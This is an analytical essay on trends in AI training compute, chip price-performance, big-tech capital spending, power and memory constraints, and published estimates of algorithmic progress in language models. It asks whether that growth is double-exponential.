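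Epoch AI's measure avoids most of the problem with Huang's law because it multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the length leaves the score unchanged. But the GB300 is based on a Blackwell chip, the B300, that is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its score is therefore about 50% higher at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives the GB300 roughly 200 times the P100's performance. The B300's 4-bit speed would give about 180 times and its 8-bit speed about 120, so Epoch AI's figure seems to rely on 4-bit calculations. Programs that need longer numbers would have gained less from Blackwell than the table suggests.

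Prices add further uncertainty because large buyers negotiate privately and Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay to have them made. This valuation helps explain why Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. A large shift towards such chips would raise the average again, partly because the calculation would no longer include Nvidia's profit margin.

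Comparing the 49% with older estimates is not enough to show that progress is accelerating. Del Sozzo and colleagues quote an estimate of 30% a year from Epoch AI's earlier work, well below their own 41%. They attribute the gap to Epoch AI's wider selection of 170 devices and to its separate treatment of ordinary circuits and matrix-multiplication circuits. Differences in method can therefore change the estimate by more than ten percentage points even if the pace of progress stays the same.

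### Growth in total compute

Total compute has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) has most of the current figures. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres separately.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
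| Record for a single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The computing power of new chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but growth has since slowed. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data from January, gives 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but that period includes the 2023 surge. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. The yearly growth factor has more than halved since 2023, whereas in a double exponential it would rise.

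Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. Compute per dollar improves only 1.49-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 (5 divided by 1.49) that companies covered by spending more on extra chips and longer runs. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, though the comparison is approximate because the price data start in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020.

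If companies stopped increasing what they spend on each training run and chips kept improving at the same rate, training compute would grow about sevenfold in five years. On the current trend, it would grow more than 3,000-fold.

Capital spending by the largest technology companies has risen more slowly than the cost of training. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 1.8 times as much. With the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance, the computing power these companies can buy each year grows 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI measured in chip sales.

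The remaining factor of about 1.9 in the fivefold growth of training compute must come from the largest runs using a growing share of the available chips, running for longer, or both.

There is a limit to how much training runs can grow by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is in progress, and that this capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If a run's computing power grew fivefold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world in less than five years. Longer runs would delay that point. But companies also need chips for experiments and for their customers, and several of them train large models at once, so the supply of chips would constrain growth well before one run used them all.

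The capital-spending figures are only a rough guide to spending on AI training, because they include land, buildings and power equipment, and many of the chips are used to serve customers instead of training models. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of investment in technical infrastructure.

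Accounting methods differ too. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, in which a company pays for equipment over time. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, puts Amazon's spending for the same quarter at $75.8 billion. The totals for the four companies also exclude Oracle and SpaceX, which are building large AI data centres.

### Money

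Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, and their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. He also says the quarter's total equaled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Capital spending therefore grew 1.6-fold in 2025 and was on course to grow 1.8-fold in 2026. Growth was accelerating, though two years of rapid growth could simply be a building boom.

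The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of the cash their businesses generate. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their cash from operations rose by 29% to $542.9 billion. Spending had not exceeded operating cash since 2011. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* predicted in June that this would happen in the third quarter.

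Borrowing can cover the gap for some time. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's thinks most of the large companies can take on more debt, but warns that higher financing costs could eventually hold back spending. S&P expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

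Shareholders have become less patient. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in one day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Weak growth in its search business also contributed to the fall. A lack of demand for AI computing wasn't the cause, since Microsoft's finance chief said that customers still wanted more than the company could supply.

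Forecasters expect spending to keep growing in 2027, but more slowly. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion, 1.4 times as much as in 2026. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, that would buy about twice as much new computing power as in 2026, compared with the current 2.5-fold increase. Moody's expects spending by its group of six companies to rise from more than $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. S&P forecasts more than $1.3 trillion, but its total includes SpaceX, which Finance.ua says plans to spend $278 billion that year.

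The four companies' capital spending could not keep growing 1.8-fold a year until 2030, because it would then reach about $7 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of current US GDP.

### Power, memory and construction

Electricity use grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 55% a year. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity they need therefore grows about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects the same growth rate for AI's total energy demand.

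In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. By July, Epoch AI's estimate was tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's demand.

Getting enough electricity to one site is harder than generating it. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt. Epoch AI calculated in April 2025 that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts (PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). Nine gigawatts is about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

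According to Moody's, getting a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Several American projects are therefore planning their own power plants. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, and Epoch AI expects this to become more common.

Memory may run short sooner. Moody's says buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028. More money can't quickly fix a shortage, because extra supply requires new factories or production lines.

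Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how lead times grow with the size of a project. A company that needs a few thousand chips can rent them within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one or two years. At $10–30 billion, a project may need a very large data centre and its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, chipmakers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

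These delays matter because investors don't commit a trillion dollars at once. They pay for one expansion and see whether it earns money before funding another, so longer lead times delay each decision. When Epoch AI estimated the effect of these delays, OpenAI's computing equipment was worth over $15 billion, and its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

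The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's main estimate is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, but near the end of the essay it uses an estimate of eight months and says four months is plausible.

Some construction has gone faster than Epoch AI assumed. In the essay, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. According to the November update, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, which is within the essay's range for very large sites.

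Even so, Hyperion would be too small to keep the single-site record growing at its present rate. The current record holder, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Unless another site is much larger than Hyperion by then, growth at the largest sites will have slowed.

### Whether growth can continue to 2030

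The case for continued growth rests mainly on physical feasibility. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined electric power, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that companies could probably carry out training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Power and chip production were the tightest constraints, according to The Decoder.

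In Epoch AI's most recent listing, the largest publicly known training run was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The study's limit of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 400 times larger. Training runs would reach it in early 2029 if they grew fivefold a year, and in late 2029 if they grew fourfold. The study therefore supports roughly the current pace until the end of the decade, but leaves little room for acceleration.

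In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest models at the time of the report, on clusters costing around $200 billion. It argues that investors could justify this spending because the revenues of leading AI companies were tripling every year and, at that rate, would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on exponential revenue growth to support exponential compute growth, so the case for the spending weakens if revenue growth slows.

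Some doubt that funding will keep growing. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that the slowdown will begin in about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would then take until around 2050.

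Epoch AI's figures give nearly the same date. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If spending stopped growing in 2029 and only price-performance improved, by 49% a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years, until 2052.

However, spending is unlikely to stop growing. If it grew by only 29% a year, as the five companies' operating cash did in 2026, and price-performance kept improving at its recent rate, the computing power added each year would still be 1.9 times the previous year's.

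## How fast are AI algorithms improving?

According to most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold every year. Algorithms therefore seem to be improving faster than the price-performance of chips. But the rate is uncertain. In Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, published estimates and their error bars ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Recent estimates tend to be higher than older ones. This could mean that the growth rate is rising, as a double exponential requires, but much of the difference could come from changes in what researchers measured and how.

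### Tracking a fixed level of performance

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of performance and compare how much compute it takes to reach it in different years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They retrained newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than in 2012 (recounted in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The required compute had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year.

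This method requires no theory of how compute affects performance, but it requires several models that perform equally well, and there are usually few. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ten narrow ranges of capability, each containing 6 to 12 language models. The estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed for the same performance ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year.

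The estimated rate of improvement also depends on the direction of the comparison. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that 2020's methods would need to match 2024's performance with the compute that 2024's methods would save in matching 2020's performance. The two factors differ whenever a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to.

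### Fitting an equation to many models

The standard historical estimate of algorithmic progress in language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted one equation to models of all sizes from 2012 to 2023, so they didn't have to search for equally good models to compare. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 230 models had all the information they needed: a publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training text, and a score on one of three standard collections of text. Because models from the same paper tend to be similar, they kept at most three from each, which removed about 50 more.

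The scores measure loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Earlier research on transformers had found that loss depends on the size of the network and the amount of data roughly as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. The team added progress over time by assuming that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

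L = E + A / (N · e^(n(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(d(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. If n were 0.5, a network would perform like one from the year before with 1.65 times as many parameters. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d even when N and D stay the same. The compute needed to reach a given loss then halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

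The team compared about 90 versions of the equation on how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Most versions, including the preferred one, set E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Epoch AI now lists the study's estimate as threefold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 based on updated data.

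At the fitted rate, algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. This total is an extrapolation, because the team never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The study covers pretraining but not post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

The equation's main limitation as a test of the double-exponential claim is that it treats n and d as constants. This assumes ordinary exponential progress, so the equation's good fit doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

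### When better-funded laboratories also have better methods

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill of MIT disputes this in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are, so the two are probably correlated. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, researchers who fit the equation will attribute some of the methods' benefit to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. They will overestimate it if the best methods belong to laboratories with little compute.

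Even a modest correlation can have a large effect. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. Suppose also that, in any given year, a laboratory with ten times as much compute as another has methods that are twice as efficient. Its models will perform as though it had 20 times as much compute. With s = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, someone who ignores the difference in methods will estimate their yearly gain as

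e^((ln 3 − s · ln 5) / (1 + s)) = 1.6

instead of 3. If the laboratory with more compute had methods half as efficient, s would be −0.30 and the estimate would be 9.6. The same true rate could therefore produce estimates that differ sixfold.

According to a review by Epoch AI, progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study suggests, which would mean a halving time of more than six years. The reviewer, who also worked on that study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

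One way to reduce the bias is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It divided the models into three periods by release date. Methods shared across the industry were 7.5 times as efficient in the last period as in the first. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5-fold a year.

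The estimated differences between developers were large. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. All the major developers outperformed the small ones at equal compute, which is the kind of correlation that makes estimates of progress too low. Among the major developers, those with smaller models seemed to be more efficient, which would make the estimates too high, but this pattern was not statistically significant.

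Estimating each developer separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because efficiency still varied 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles after the team allowed for developer and date. The 7.5-fold figure also depends heavily on which models are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the team's coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, but for the larger half of those models they imply 51-fold. Some of the compute figures are outsiders' guesses, because several leading companies don't publish them.

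### Estimates for recent models

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what people now use language models for, but newer benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues solved this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores from models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to place both kinds of benchmark on the same scale.

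They then related capability to training compute F with the equation C = k · ln F + b, where b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data for this, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six every year (e^(0.297 / 0.168)).

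The estimate is very sensitive to k. The value from LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold a year and the value from LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all the models with known compute, instead of from these families, gives 2.7-fold. Fitting compute and release date together gives about twentyfold, even though all four figures come from largely the same data.

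*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a lower central estimate of threefold a year, which Epoch AI reports with an interval of 2 to 40. In the paper's model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so the two would slow down together.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. The essay, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, fits a trend line to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year, including post-training. According to Epoch AI, the author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

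"Catch-up" refers to the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. It can be very fast because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. The small model then looks extremely efficient because the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason. Mertens and colleagues found the fastest gains well below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers over the study period, and 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

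A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued in the comments that the estimate was too high because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. The author accepted these as important limitations. The reader also objected that newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training, but the author saw that as a real algorithmic advance, like the switch to the transformer.

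People inside AI companies can see results that outside researchers can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that companies regularly find ways to make training more efficient, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10 (quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). He gave the older rate of progress as 1.68-fold a year, the 2020 figure for image recognition, and guessed that the current rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He thought progress had probably sped up, but noted that the older figure left out hardware and how efficiently programs use it. It isn't clear how much of the increase from 1.68 to 4 comes from including them.

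| Source | Method | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed accuracy in image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Equation for loss, pretraining only | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 2019–2025 | 3-fold | 2–40 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Benchmark scores, adjusted for developer | 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | 1.6–11 across groups of models |
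| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 across model families |
| MIRI | Fixed capability, with post-training | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 (80%, overall guess) |
| Amodei | Informed guess | 2025 | 4-fold | – |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature, with post-training | 2026 | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |

"Several-fold a year" is about as precise as this evidence allows. As a check, Epoch AI's review compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model did much better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, and the difference corresponds to a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

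### The falling price of using a model

Estimates of training efficiency are easy to confuse with estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper to use, but one can improve without the other. For instance, a company can train a small model for longer on more text, which makes training less efficient but each answer cheaper.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, so that a reasoning model with cheap tokens but long answers would not look cheaper than it was. It then compared the models that offered the best available performance for their price. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of the AIME,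 an American mathematics competition. The third benchmark, on software engineering, had only 13 data points, too few to establish that the cost fell at all.

Part of the fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so hosts can't charge much more than their costs. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the team attributed 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year to algorithms, with 90% intervals of about 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8. Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49-fold a year would give 3.1-fold for both.

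This threefold figure applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted price of a given score fell 1.9-fold a year on the mathematics questions but rose slightly on the science questions. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because new records required larger models and longer reasoning.

### Has the rate itself risen?

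In order of publication, several of the central estimates rise from 1.7-fold a year to 2.7, then 6, then 10. This rise does not by itself show that algorithmic progress is double exponential, because the two oldest estimates cover much of the same period and concern different tasks.

A second study of image recognition shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* replaced the single accuracy target with a fitted equation, much like the one its researchers later used for language models. This gave a halving time of nine months instead of 16, which raises the yearly gain from 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold. The change in method alone closes most of the gap with the 2.7-fold estimate for language models. The later estimates vary even more with method, ranging from 2.7-fold to twentyfold in the combined benchmark data.

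Testing for acceleration requires applying the same method to earlier and later models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this by allowing the rate of progress to change once, and tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the date of the change. Progress was faster after the change in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They did not consider this strong evidence of a large acceleration, and acknowledged that the test could miss a smaller one. Their interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so even a threefold acceleration would fit inside it.

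Mertens and colleagues' three periods allow a more recent comparison. Their coefficients imply that efficiency was 7.8 times its first-period level in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and 7.5 times that level in the last. They therefore measured no gain after the middle period. The errors are large, so progress probably didn't stop, but there is no sign of acceleration. However, the team left out reasoning models, where a recent acceleration would be most likely to appear.

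Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A one-off gain like this can look like a faster trend. If methods improve threefold a year and a tenfold jump also occurs within a two-year period, the measured rate for those two years is 9.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's guess of ten. After that, the rate returns to threefold.

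Counting more kinds of progress has a similar effect. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training brings a threefold gain each year, without giving its reasoning. Combined with a threefold gain from pretraining, the total is ninefold a year. If both had always improved at these rates, the total would always have been ninefold, and older studies, which measured only pretraining, would have missed half of it on a logarithmic scale.

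There are still reasons to think progress has sped up somewhat. Amodei believes it has, Epoch AI's review calls it possible, and METR's findings about Anthropic also suggest it. None of this shows that the rate keeps rising. If reasoning training gave a one-time boost, estimates based only on models released after its introduction should fall back towards the older rate, whereas under a double exponential they should be higher than today's and keep increasing. Outsiders can't make that comparison because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for post-training.

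## What produced the measured algorithmic gains?

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much a model should have improved from extra training compute, then attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. The rest might come from a steady supply of new ideas, better training text, or a few old ideas that help more as training runs get larger.

### Taking a transformer apart

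Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated for the decade to 2023. They took a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older alternative. After each swap, they retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

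| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the network's parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Other common schedules | under 1.05-fold |

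The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. When the team reverted four components at once to recreate an early transformer, the difference predicted from their separate gains was 3.55-fold, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. The measured figure is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gave 2.7-fold. Switching from an LSTM to the modern transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

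The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than an original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Published estimates for changes the team did not test add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the tested changes, these give a total gain of about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

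### An advantage that grows with compute

The team then trained LSTMs, early transformers and modern transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, all on the same collection of web text. For each type they fitted

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent a determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The inventions since 2017 therefore made transformers slightly more efficient at every size, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope of the curve.

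Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is therefore scale-dependent, growing as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The measured gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, slightly higher than in the paper's earlier version. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

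Gundlach and colleagues describe the 77-fold figure as close to an earlier estimate of 60-fold, which they credit to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. This is probably a mix-up, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and mentioned in the same passage Hernandez and Brown's finding that a transformer matched an older translation model with 61 times less compute. The estimates by Gundlach and Ho for the transformer differ by a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of all algorithmic progress in Ho's 2024 study and nearly three quarters in Gundlach's newer one.

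Part of the disagreement may come from the 2024 equation, which assumes that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the transformer's advantage grew as training runs got larger, much of that growth would appear in the equation as an effect of time. The 2024 study also did not control for the length of text that models processed at once, and transformers do better on long passages.

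### The Chinchilla rule

The other scale-dependent change concerns whether to use a given amount of compute to train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to make the network larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

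With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 10 billion parameters and 208 billion tokens. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his experiments, a flaw in how he counted parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of every training run.

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that the correction saves. It gives these values:

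| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0-fold |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2-fold |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3-fold |

Kaplan's rule worked well enough at the scale where he tested it, and wasted much compute only when training runs grew. The gain from correcting it also grows faster at larger scales, rising by a factor of 1.2 over the first tenfold increase in compute in the table and 2.1 over the last. If compute grew at a constant rate, progress measured from Kaplan's rule would appear to accelerate every year, even though researchers corrected the rule only once. The acceleration eventually stops because, in the formula, the gain's growth levels off at about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

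The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule they followed.

### How much the reconstruction explains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they give for a notable 2023 model, and multiplied the gains together. The shares in the last column are logarithmic, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

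| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is equivalent to a 2.1-fold improvement each year from 2012 to 2023. It is 6.5 times lower than 22,000, which is quite close for an estimate of this kind.

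The main weakness is the extrapolation. No training run in the study used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the team extended its curves by a factor of at least 10,000. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated further, to about 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI's review called heroic. Over that range, small errors in the slopes greatly change the result. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP held fixed.

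An error of that size is possible because the LSTMs may not have been fully optimized. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers but have published little on doing the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team did check that its one-layer LSTMs outperformed its two-layer ones, and its transformer exponents agree with another study's.

The share attributed to scale-dependent changes could also be too low. The 2.6-fold figure includes a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one finding a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

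### Measured progress without new inventions

Suppose researchers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, while companies kept training the same design with 4.1 times as much compute every year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7-fold, every year. By 2023, compute would have grown nearly 1,200-fold and the advantage 15-fold. Someone who compared the 2023 models with LSTMs would record a 15-fold algorithmic gain since 2018, even though the models had no algorithmic gain over the 2018 transformer.

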